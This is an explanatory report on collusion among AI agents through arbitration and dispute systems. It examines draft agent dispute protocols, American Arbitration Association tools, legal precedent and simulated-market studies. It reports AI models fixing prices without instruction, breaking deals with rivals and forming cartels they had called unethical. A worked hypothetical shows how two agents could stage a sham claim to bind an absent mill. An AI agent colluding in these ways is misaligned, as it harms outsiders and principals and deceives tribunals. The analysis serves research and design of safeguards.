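# Collusion among AI agents through courts, arbitration and other dispute-resolution systems

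## What does it mean to collude through a dispute system?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, for example by buying goods, negotiating terms or filing a claim. Agents that buy and sell will run into disagreements, and companies have begun to draft automated procedures for settling them. Like courts and arbitration services, these are dispute systems, meaning procedures that end a disagreement with a ruling or a recorded settlement. People have sometimes used such procedures to cooperate against someone who wasn't taking part in them. There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents could do the same, so any answer has to draw on what people have done in courts and arbitrations, and on what AI agents have done elsewhere, mostly in simulated markets.

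Suppose two bakeries buy flour from the same mill, each through its own purchasing agent. Both contracts use the mill's standard terms, which promise "morning delivery" and set a penalty for lateness. One bakery resells a few sacks to the other on the same terms. The buying agent then files a claim that the sacks arrived at eight, which is too late to count as morning for a baker. The selling agent doesn't contest the claim, so an automated arbitrator hears only one side. It rules that "morning" means before six and orders a $40 refund. Nobody tells the mill about the case. A week later, both agents cite the ruling to claim penalties from the mill for a year of eight o'clock deliveries.

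Two drafts posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, already describe the pieces of this story. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) sets out a framework in which AI agents file and resolve disputes themselves. *ADRP* (the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol; Stone, 2026) lets only principals file, but requires arbitrators to cite or distinguish earlier rulings on similar contract templates. The mill could ask a later arbitrator to distinguish the bakers' ruling, but it would start at a disadvantage on a point it never had the chance to argue. The mill is an outsider, the term for someone who is affected by a dispute's outcome but is not a party to it.

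### What counts as collusion

Lawyers called the bakers' manoeuvre collusion long before anyone applied the word to software. The World English Historical Dictionary traces "collusion" to the Latin for playing together, and quotes a 1641 law glossary in which it means a lawsuit that one person brings against another with the other's agreement. A law dictionary of 1809 adds the purpose, such as "to defraud a third person of his right". The entry *Collusion* in Ballentine's Law Dictionary (1916) still refers to cheating a third party "by the forms of law". Economists use the word mainly for cartels, which are groups of competitors who agree to keep prices up, limit output or divide a market. Most research on collusion among AI agents uses the economists' meaning.

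*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition in that research, defining AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The paper contrasts this with the ordinary understanding, in which two or more parties cooperate secretly at the expense of others and usually break some law, rule or ethical standard. Parts of that understanding fit software badly. It may make little sense to ask whether a simple trading algorithm intended to collude. The line between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not, may blur for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours. The agents also need not start as rivals. They may have had compatible aims from the beginning, though not the aims that people wanted them to have.

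The word "unwanted" does not specify who must object. Collusion through a dispute system is better defined by whom it harms, as cooperation between parties who should be independent or opposed, at the expense of their principals or of outsiders. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents that share a task, instead defines collusion as a coalition steering the group away from the objective its designer set. That definition works less well for disputes, where the parties are meant to have different objectives. Collusion through a dispute system does not have to be secret, and the bakers' agents put everything on the record except the fact that they wanted the same ruling.

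### Why a judge needs real opponents

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair may be perfectly impartial, but she isn't adjudicating in this sense because nobody has a guaranteed right to argue their case to her. The mill received a ruling, but the process was not adjudication by Fuller's test. Arbitration is adjudication by a private judge whom the parties or their contract appoint. A settlement is an agreement between the parties that ends the dispute without a ruling on who was right.

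Fuller also saw that honest rulings can have effects beyond the case being decided. If a court holds that a railway was negligent not to build an underpass at one crossing, there may be nothing to distinguish that crossing from the others on the line. But in Fuller's example the railway is in court and has good reason to explain what underpasses cost. Its presence matters because the judge relies on the parties for information. In an adversarial system, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) describes it, the parties define the issues and investigate the facts while the judge stays neutral and largely passive.

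Economists have tried to work out when this arrangement produces the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who supply verifiable information to a decision maker. It finds that competition between the parties is not generally enough if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, but that sufficiently opposed interests reduce how much the decision maker needs to know. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) explains that all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, some party wants them known. In the bakers' case, suppose the mill had delivered at eight for ten years and no baker had ever complained. Neither party to the first claim mentions that fact because it hurts them both, and the one firm it would help is absent.

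Opposition also gives parties a reason to gather evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which gathering evidence takes effort that nobody else can observe. In that model, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one unbiased investigator or cost the decision maker less. Allied parties have no such reason to look for evidence beyond what they need to support their shared story.

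Competition does not always reveal more information than collusion, though. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each publish test results, but only for their own drug. Each drug has a one-in-five chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if the chance of success is above one half. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes, and patients would learn more if the companies colluded. This changes if each company can also test the other's drug. In general, if any one party can reveal by itself as much as all of them could together, collusion never yields more information than competition. The model assumes that evidence is free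 and public, so it is only a guide to real disputes, but it suggests that opposition protects a ruling best when each side can obtain and produce the other's records.

*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) raises a further doubt. It finds that when parties can misrepresent facts, there are always some conditions under which a judge who investigates learns more than one who listens to two opponents. The bakers' arbitrator did not investigate and had no opponents to listen to.

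*Lord v. Veazie* (1850) closely resembles the bakers' case. John Veazie sold Nathaniel Lord 250 shares in a railroad company. The deed also promised that the company's stockholders had the right to navigate part of a river in Maine, and within weeks Lord sued Veazie over that promise. The two men agreed on the facts, had the lower court enter judgment as a formality, and took the question to the U.S. Supreme Court. Wyman Moor, a rival who was already fighting Veazie over the same right in the Maine courts, learned of the case only after it had reached the Supreme Court. The Court found that Lord and Veazie had the same interest, opposed to that of people who had known nothing of the suit, and treated the judgment as void.

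### What colluders gain from a tribunal

Two agents could coordinate by sending each other messages, but unlike a ruling, those messages would bind nobody else. The Basel Institute on Governance's *A Toolkit for Arbitrators* (2019) notes that arbitral awards are generally enforceable like court decisions. In Stone's draft, the effect is more immediate because payment software releases or refunds money in escrow (held by a third party until a condition is met) based on the ruling.

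A ruling can also give competitors a way to explain payments between them. An auditor will eventually ask about the payments, and a lost claim is a good explanation. A toolkit from the Basel Institute on Governance describes how money launderers can exploit this. Two parties who both know that the funds are illicit invent a dispute and obtain an award that supplies "an apparently legitimate title" for the transfer. Members of a cartel could compensate each other in the same way, though this is an inference and the toolkit does not report it.

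Colluding parties can also use a dispute to monitor and punish each other. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), stable collusion requires that members can detect cheating and credibly punish it. Openness can help them. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises to one another through public announcements, and made the companies stop publishing their non-binding intentions. In a sealed-bid auction, by contrast, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others notice. A claim over an unpaid invoice discloses prices, quantities and dates to the other side under the pretext of giving evidence, and an order to pay damages can serve as the punishment. The paper covers markets and auctions, and does not show a tribunal being used for either detection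 or punishment.

### Four routes

Collusion can pass through a dispute system in four ways.

1. In a sham dispute, the two sides are not really opposed and bring a case because they want the same ruling.
2. In a real dispute settled at others' expense, the quarrel is genuine but the agreement that ends it leaves a principal or an outsider to bear the cost.
3. Under capture, the people or systems that judge have come to serve one group of users or owners.
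4. In a cartel's tribunal, competitors use rulings to hold one another to a deal against their customers.

Real schemes may combine them. The New York Law Journal (2026) describes a sham arbitration in Cairo with captured judges. A vice president of the arbitration centre persuaded the claimants' lawyers to bring the case, then appointed arbitrators who awarded $18 billion against two oil companies. American courts refused to enforce the award, and Egyptian courts convicted the arbitrators of fraud. The article describes fraud of this kind as still relatively rare in commercial arbitration, partly on the grounds that companies keep choosing to arbitrate. It also notes that hard statistics are difficult to find, and any statistics would leave out schemes that nobody has uncovered.

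### Who loses, and who gave the instruction

In the invented case, the bakeries gain at the mill's expense. The reverse can happen if a bakery's agent colludes against its own principal. Suppose one bakery has a good claim against the mill for $5,000. Its agent's developer trains the agent on ratings, so the agent settles the claim for $500 in exchange for a top rating from the mill's agent.

The difference matters because it determines who has a reason to object. A bakery that finds out it has lost $4,500 will read the logs and replace the agent. When the principals profit, nobody inside the case has that motive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that if agents work across company boundaries and collusion benefits both them and their principals, a shared agreement has to require the controls, because each company cannot be left to impose them on itself. Outsiders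 are in a weak position to ask for such rules. In Stone's draft, the parties to a dispute are always the two principals, so the mill would have no role.

It also matters whether anyone told the agents to collude. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can collude without their developers intending it, since they may learn that it is profitable. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs colluded without communicating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical marketplace where each seller tells its agent only to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, so prices stay up even though the agents never message each other. In an uninstructed version of the bakers' case, agents that had filed many claims would similarly learn that uncontested claims succeed, and would stop contesting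 each other's. None of these works describes an experiment that tests whether agents before a tribunal would do this.

Whether agents were instructed to collude and whom they harm are separate questions, but some combinations are more likely than others. A principal has little reason to order its agent to work against it, so collusion against principals will mostly be uninstructed, unless a developer or a dishonest employee has written the instructions. Collusion against outsiders can easily be instructed or uninstructed. Uninstructed collusion is difficult for the law to handle. In *Lord v. Veazie*, the Court could find that two men had made a contract for the purpose of bringing a suit, but two agents that came to behave the same way without instructions may have had no such purpose. There may not even be two independent parties, because a single company could cheaply run the agents on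 both sides of a claim. In *Cleveland v. Chamberlain* (1861), the Court threw out a case in which one man had become the real party on both sides.

### Honest parties do the same things

Almost every step in the bakers' scheme also has a legitimate use. In *Lord v. Veazie* itself, the Court praised the "amicable action" for saving everyone expense. In such an action, parties with a real dispute admit facts they know to be true and skip needless formalities. In the United States, families and insurers sometimes file a friendly suit over a child's injury so that a guardian and a court will review the settlement. A party's silence is also weak evidence of collusion. *Collusive Suit*, an encyclopedia entry on American constitutional law, explains that courts may enter judgment against a party who never contests the claim, so long as the two sides' ultimate interests are opposed.

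Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion, and warn that heavy penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should. The same difficulty affects the Basel Institute on Governance's warning signs for sham arbitration, which include a very one-sided dispute and a respondent who more or less admits liability or settles too early. An agent would trigger both signs if its principal owed the money and had told it to pay without contesting the claim.

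## How do the dispute systems being built for AI agents work?

Whether the bakers' scheme could succeed depends on the rules of the system that hears the claim. The two internet drafts contain fairly detailed rules, and both come from vendors. Ben Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which would publish the list of approved arbitrators under his protocol. Vivek Kotecha's company, Consulate, offers a dispute service based on his own protocol.

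Neither draft is an adopted internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force lists Stone's September 2026 draft as an individual document outside its formal publication streams, and Kotecha's draft expired in April 2026. The first version of Stone's protocol was intended for the standards track, but the current one is only informational. The draft's acknowledgements credit the deadlines and fees to "Quantifier", one of nine agents in a brainstorming session. These figures are best read as first guesses, because the draft lists their calibration as an open question.

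### A hotel in the wrong Portland

Stone's starting point is that software can keep a log showing what an agent did and revealing any later tampering, but the log can't show that the agent did what its principal wanted. In the draft's example, a small business tells an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, meaning Portland, Oregon, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine.

Before its agent buys anything, the business signs a dispute policy, called an Arbitration Mandate, which fixes the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. Without one, the agent can't take part in any transaction that allows disputes. The business can replace its policy, but deals already under way stay under the old one.

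Software can settle some disputes without an arbitrator. If someone has altered the log, or the agent exceeded its written authority, software can establish this and move the money directly. Disputes about quality or meaning go to arbitrators. A buyer can prevent some of these by attaching tests to its order that software runs on delivery, such as a check that the hotel's address is in Oregon. The business in the example did not attach any tests.

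The agent notices the problem and sends its principal a flag, a short signed warning with no binding effect. Only the principal can turn the flag into a claim, and it must do so within 72 hours. The principal can also file without a flag, or name a delegate in advance to file on its behalf. The draft's examples of delegates are a part-time general counsel and a compliance team, but no rule requires the delegate to be human. If a company could appoint an AI agent, the rule that only principals file would do much less to keep agents from filing claims.

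The business files and pays a $25 fee. The size of the transaction largely determines the fee, the deadlines and the kind of judge:

| | Up to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Judges | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
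| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Escrow period | 7 days | 21 days |

A separate tier for instant trades allows no disputes. The draft contradicts itself on what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of limits, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, so that nobody can win by overloading the arbitrators.

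A random function draws the judges from the pool, so neither side picks them. Its starting point is a hash of the filing, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it. The parties can't predict the draw, but anyone can check it afterwards. SwarmSync still decides who is in the pool, and the draft acknowledges that a single operator might come to dominate the pool.

Both sides then submit evidence, up to 20 files in total. The business submits its order, which mentions Portland without a state, and the log of its agent's reasoning. The hotel's side points out that the order contained no tests. The AI panel finds the order ambiguous and the agent's choice reasonable, but accepts that the business wanted Oregon. It splits the money 70/30, so $175 goes back to the business and the hotel keeps $75. The signed ruling takes precedence over the original log but leaves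 it intact, and the escrow then pays out.

The business recovers only $12.50 of its $25 fee. Under the draft, a filer who wins gets the full fee back, one who loses but brought new evidence gets half, and one whose claim was frivolous gets nothing. The draft classes a 70% refund as a loss with new evidence. That leaves the business with $162.50 from the claim after the fee. The example omits the arbitrators' pay, which the draft elsewhere sets at 2% of the transaction ($5 here) and takes from the losing side's escrow.

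This is a harsh result for the hotel, which supplied the room that the business's own agent had ordered. The hotel could appeal within 12 hours for $37.50, one and a half times the original fee. A panel of five from a different part of the pool would hear the appeal, and a decision would need four votes. There is no second appeal.

The ruling then enters a permanent index, sorted by the order's template, the type of claim, the result and the arbitrator. Arbitrators in later cases with a similar gap about location will have to address the ruling. In the first version of the protocol, past rulings can be found only by fingerprint. Stone leaves tools that search by similarity to the next version.

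### The bakers' claim under Stone's rules

Some of these limits would hamper the bakers. A buyer has 72 hours to dispute a small delivery, so claims for a year of late flour would arrive long after the deadline. Stone also suggests capping each principal's filings at 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days, so a bakery that made 200 purchases a month could file one claim a month. The cap is meant to stop wealthy companies from harassing others with claims, but it would also slow anyone exploiting a favorable precedent. The bakers could still use their ruling against the mill's next delivery.

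Obtaining the ruling would be cheap. The filing fee deters people who expect to lose, so it wouldn't deter the claimant in a sham dispute, who expects to win. If the resold sacks cost $200, the first bakery would post $20 and get it all back. The $40 refund would only move from one bakery to the other, so together they would lose $4, which is the arbitrators' 2%.

The draft's final check would not catch colluding parties. Software confirms that the log is intact, that the arbitrator held valid credentials when signing, and that the signatures match. Anyone can repeat the check offline and must get the same answer. The check establishes that an authorised arbitrator ruled on an unaltered record, but it does not test whether the parties wanted different outcomes. No rule in the draft requires the two principals to be independent of each other.

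The bakers also benefit when a party doesn't respond. If a buyer doesn't object within the window, the delivery counts as approved and the seller gets paid. The draft has no rule for a seller who never answers a claim, so the panel would presumably decide on the buyer's evidence alone. Nobody has to notify the mill. The draft doesn't specify whether outsiders can search the index. If they can, the mill could watch for rulings on its own template, but it couldn't appeal them.

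### Agents that file and answer for themselves

In Kotecha's draft, the agents conduct the case. The claimant's agent sends the dispute service a structured message with the parties, the amount, the contract and the evidence. A sample claim asks for $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. The dispute service notifies the other agent, which can admit or deny each point, raise defences and make a counterclaim. If that agent doesn't answer in time, the dispute service may issue a default judgment. Otherwise both agents submit evidence to a panel that may mix AI and human judges. The panel issues a signed award in two formats, one for software and one for people.

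The bakers would find this easier than Stone's procedure because no person has to approve the filing. The second agent can also produce the ruling by not responding to the claim, if the service's rules allow default judgments.

Kotecha leaves the procedural rules, the fees, the selection of judges and the workings of AI judges to whoever runs the service. The draft recommends that the service consider judges' qualifications, cost, bias audits and, where the rules permit, the parties' preferences. Parties should be able to challenge a judge for bias, which protects a party whose opponent has found a friendly judge. But two parties who want the same ruling have no reason to challenge the judge.

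The draft's sample award is public and has "persuasive" value in later cases. Under the draft, services should also offer confidential proceedings on request. The mill would have a chance of noticing the bakers' case only if the award were public.

The draft is unpolished in places. For example, it refers to enforcement under a "Federal Dispute Act", apparently meaning the Federal Arbitration Act, the US law that makes most arbitration agreements binding.

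### The threats each draft considers

Stone's security section discusses collusion only among arbitrators. Stone warns that four of five arbitrators could fix a case, and recommends a pool with varied operators, jurisdictions and model providers. Stone also recommends watching for pairs of arbitrators whose rulings correlate, and checking a random sample of rulings against an independent panel. Kotecha's draft does not mention collusion. It lists threats including replayed messages, tampered evidence, floods of spam claims and stolen keys.

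Neither draft mentions collusion between the two parties. Both assume that a dishonest party wants to cheat its opponent or disrupt the service. Stone comes closest, warning that long chains of delegation can hide whom an agent ultimately acts for. Through such a chain, one company could end up behind both sides of a claim, as a human litigant did in *Cleveland v. Chamberlain*. The draft limits the length of these chains and sends disputes among sub-agents back to the original principal, but it doesn't consider what happens if both sides have the same principal. The random checks might catch a sham dispute by luck, but a second panel that read the same file would find two parties who agreed on the facts.

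The conditions for general release wouldn't reveal the problem either. Stone requires a 90-day trial first. At least 60% of disputes must then resolve automatically, no more than 2% of filings may be frivolous, and arbitrators may miss no more than 5% of their deadlines. The typical order must contain at least one real test, and nobody may have challenged the dispute policy in court. Sham claims would help meet several of these conditions. They don't count as frivolous because the filer wins, they are quick to decide because they are uncontested, and neither party has any reason to go to court.

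### An established arbitrator's version

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926, describes itself as the world's largest private provider of dispute-resolution services. It has released two systems that are sometimes discussed together with the drafts, but neither lets AI agents bring a case to an AI judge.

The American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair, according to the announcement reproduced in Cejvan (2026), *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The protocol provides evidence for later disputes, but it doesn't decide them or make an agreement enforceable. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent retrieves the terms of a deal and checks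 them against a fingerprint before paying. The payment then carries that fingerprint, so either side can later prove which terms applied.

Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires sellers to provide only a web link to their legal terms. They can also add the method for resolving disputes, the jurisdiction and a contact for filing. At the protocol's simplest level, an agent consents to the terms by going ahead with the transaction.

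Accounts differ on whether the Legal Context Protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association says it stays outside the payment path and doesn't slow or block a deal. The association helps maintain the protocol, so its account is probably right, though a company could add its own approval step.

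The protocol would help the bakers because a matching fingerprint would prove that their resale used exactly the same terms as the mill's contracts. Their ruling is worth citing against the mill because the terms are the same.

The American Arbitration Association's other system, the *AI Arbitrator*, helps a human arbitrator decide commercial and construction cases that have two parties and need only documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final award. People and companies can use the system for ordinary disputes, and it has no special procedure for AI agents. The association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* also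 advertises human arbitrators and mediators with experience in commerce between agents.

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as the first level of human oversight of the AI arbitrator. Colluding parties would approve a misleading summary, and the human arbitrator would then have only their papers to go on. The law firm Dechert describes a planned simulator that uses the same AI reasoning to produce simulated decisions. It could help honest parties decide whether to settle, but colluding parties could use it to try different sets of facts until one produced the ruling they wanted. A human arbitrator would still have to accept that ruling.

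Whether a court upholds an award may also depend on having a human arbitrator. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unsettled how much automation federal arbitration law permits. Stone's draft, which gives small claims to AI panels, does not promise that courts will enforce its dispute policy. Colluding parties might not care, because the escrow would already have paid out and neither would go to court to reverse the payment.

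### How much people use these systems

There are very few public figures on how much these systems are used. Stone's protocol has not yet gone through its trial. Kotecha's draft calls Consulate the first production deployment of his protocol, but doesn't give the number of disputes it has handled. The draft includes a registry entry for a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but only to illustrate the format. The launch materials for the Legal Context Protocol list its backers and quote a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle more than $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028, but don't report how many sellers have published their terms in the new format.

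The AI Arbitrator has at least some record of use. The American Arbitration Association reports cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster, with early results from construction disputes, but it doesn't give the number of cases. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case by March 2026. Neither source provides a set of disputes between AI agents that a researcher could search for collusion.

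### Who can file, judge and object

The systems differ most on who may file and what silence does.

| System | Who may file | Who picks the judges | If nobody objects | Can an outsider be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone) | A principal or its delegate | A random draw from SwarmSync's pool | The delivery stands once the deadline passes. The draft has no rule for an unanswered claim. | No. Only the two principals can submit evidence or appeal. |
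| Agentic Dispute Protocol (Kotecha) | An AI agent | The dispute service, by its own method | The service may rule by default. | The draft provides no way, though a service's own rules could. |
| Legal Context Protocol | Nobody, since it only records terms | The procedure that the parties choose | The agent's purchase counts as consent to the terms. | It holds no hearings. The chosen procedure decides. |
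| AI Arbitrator | A party to the dispute, if both sides opt in | The association supplies a human from its panel, which lists 17 people. | A human still reviews the papers and issues the award. | It takes only two-party cases and describes no role for outsiders. |

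## Do AI agents collude, and has anyone tested them in a dispute system?

No operator has published a set of disputes between AI agents, so the evidence on whether agents collude comes from simulated markets and shared tasks. Agents in these simulations often keep prices high or divide up products without being told to, though fairly small changes in the set-up can make them compete. A brief search found no experiment that lets agents use a tribunal as they like and measures collusion.

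### Agents that set prices without talking

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, could settle on prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with agents built on GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that these agents' prices and profits rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and that small differences in the prompt affected the size of the increase. Fish and colleagues also inserted a worry about price wars into the agents' reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were higher, which suggests that the written reasoning partly drove what the agents charged.

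More recent work shows that an agent's behavior depends heavily on what it can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) put two sellers of an identical product in a market where the cheaper one gets every buyer. In theory, the sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost, and conventional learning programs mostly did. Excluding one algorithm that often kept prices high, 20 of 21 pairings ended near the competitive price.

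The language-model agents could not message each other, and no prompt asked them to coordinate. Agents that saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds drove prices down almost to cost. The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market where the products differed. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary. They ran each variant only five times, and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

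A dispute system could give these agents the information they lacked, because a claim over an unpaid invoice reveals a rival's prices. This is an inference, since the simulated sellers had no disputes.

High prices also don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers copy a running market, force one agent to change its price for one round, and compare the rival's response with its behavior in the unaltered copy. In an enforced cartel, the rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own prices, which makes undercutting unprofitable. If the rival doesn't respond this way, the agents may have misread their market, which calls for a different remedy.

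### Agents that can talk

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs simulations in which models operate competing vending machines for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began coordinating their prices once they learned they would be competing on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and soon undercut it.

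Each model's goal was to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. The agents could report problems to management, but management sent only an automated reply, so an agent had nobody to enforce a price agreement if its partner broke it.

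Some models have formed cartels more often than others in simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" before pursuing it as "market stabilization". It evidently identified the market as simulated, so it might act differently in a real one.

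*Colosseum* tests agents that are supposed to share a goal. In one task, a team divides up software jobs and scores best when suitable agents take them without duplicating work. The researchers gave two agents a private channel, without hinting that they should use it against their teammates. The researchers tested 19 models, with ten runs per model, and compared each run with one that had no private channel.

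The private channel changed what the agents said more reliably than what they did. A language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores were 0.51 points higher on average with the channel. The pair's advantage over its teammates rose by 0.31 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The pair gained some advantage in 11 of the 19 models, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

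Some of the suspicious talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In one sample message, an agent says it will copy a poster and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and the study could not separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy. A follow-up with 50 runs of GPT-4.1-mini found a gain in the pair's advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large gain.

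An agent's role also mattered. In a hospital task, coalitions that the researchers told to pursue their own goals succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that distributed shared supplies. Coalitions of only department agents had fewer ways to influence the result. A judge or escrow operator would have similar power over others, although no agent in the study acted as a judge.

### An enforcer with fixed rules

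The experiment closest to adjudication builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who put two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 in a market for two products. Each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other's costs were reversed. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them to collude.

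Both firms in the study earn more if they divide the market. The price of each product starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit sold. If each firm responds as profitably as it can to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell for $70 each and earn it $1,800 a round. In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues report with these costs, each firm effectively took over the market for its cheaper product, though the firms often made more than the most profitable amount.

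Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using matched and mixed pairs. They compared three regimes, running each 90 times. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production. In the third, software monitored the market and punished firms that appeared to collude.

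The detector is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, and it uses no language model. It checks public market data for four patterns:

- The firms change their output sharply in the same direction.
- Their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm concentrates on one product.

The program measures dominance by squaring each firm's share of a product's sales and adding the results. An equal split gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. On Lin and colleagues' numbers, competition gives about 0.54, so complete division of the market is 86% above the competitive level. In the study, anything more than 80% above that level counts as severe collusion. Specialisation has a similar threshold.

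When the detector finds a likely violation, a second program moves the firm up a published ladder of penalties. The first step is a warning. If the problem continues, the firm pays 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. Persistent coordination can lead to a suspension (for example, five rounds), during which the firm produces nothing. A firm that recovers for two consecutive rounds earns a credit that reduces the penalty. Each round, both firms receive a notice explaining where they stand and how to recover.

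The study's condition for deterrence is *pS ≥ Δπ*, where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is its expected cost, and *Δπ* is the extra profit from colluding. By Lin and colleagues' figures, each firm earns an extra $356 a round by dividing the market. The lowest fine would take $630 of an $1,800 profit, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 56% of the time.

The enforcer reduced collusion sharply, while the written ban had no reliable effect.

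| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforcer acted in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Collusion fell in all six pairings of models. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under the written ban than with no rules.

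The study's main weakness is that it measured collusion by dominance and specialisation, two of the patterns the enforcer punished. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns without giving buyers much better prices. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that. The notices also advised firms to diversify, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice rather than the penalties.

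Other experiments give conflicting results on whether written bans work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept pricing collusively when the prompt told them not to. The studies used different models, games and wording, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting results. The evidence on mixing models also conflicts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, although a smaller model may follow a larger one's high price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable effect from pairing models made by different companies.

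The enforcer experiment shows that applying public rules to evidence, with real penalties, can suppress collusion among agents that would otherwise divide a market. But it is limited evidence about dispute systems, because the enforcer was more like a regulator than a court. It collected its own evidence and opened its own cases, and the firms could not choose it, pay it, sue each other before it or settle. Its process also failed Fuller's test for adjudication, because the firms had no chance to argue.

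Under Stone and Kotecha's draft protocols, a case starts only when someone files a claim, and the parties supply the evidence. Two firms that had successfully divided a market would have no reason to file. If one of them broke the deal, the other might file, and the same escalating warnings and fines could then help enforce the deal, provided that the rules punished a firm for selling its rival's product.

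### Are these markets too simple?

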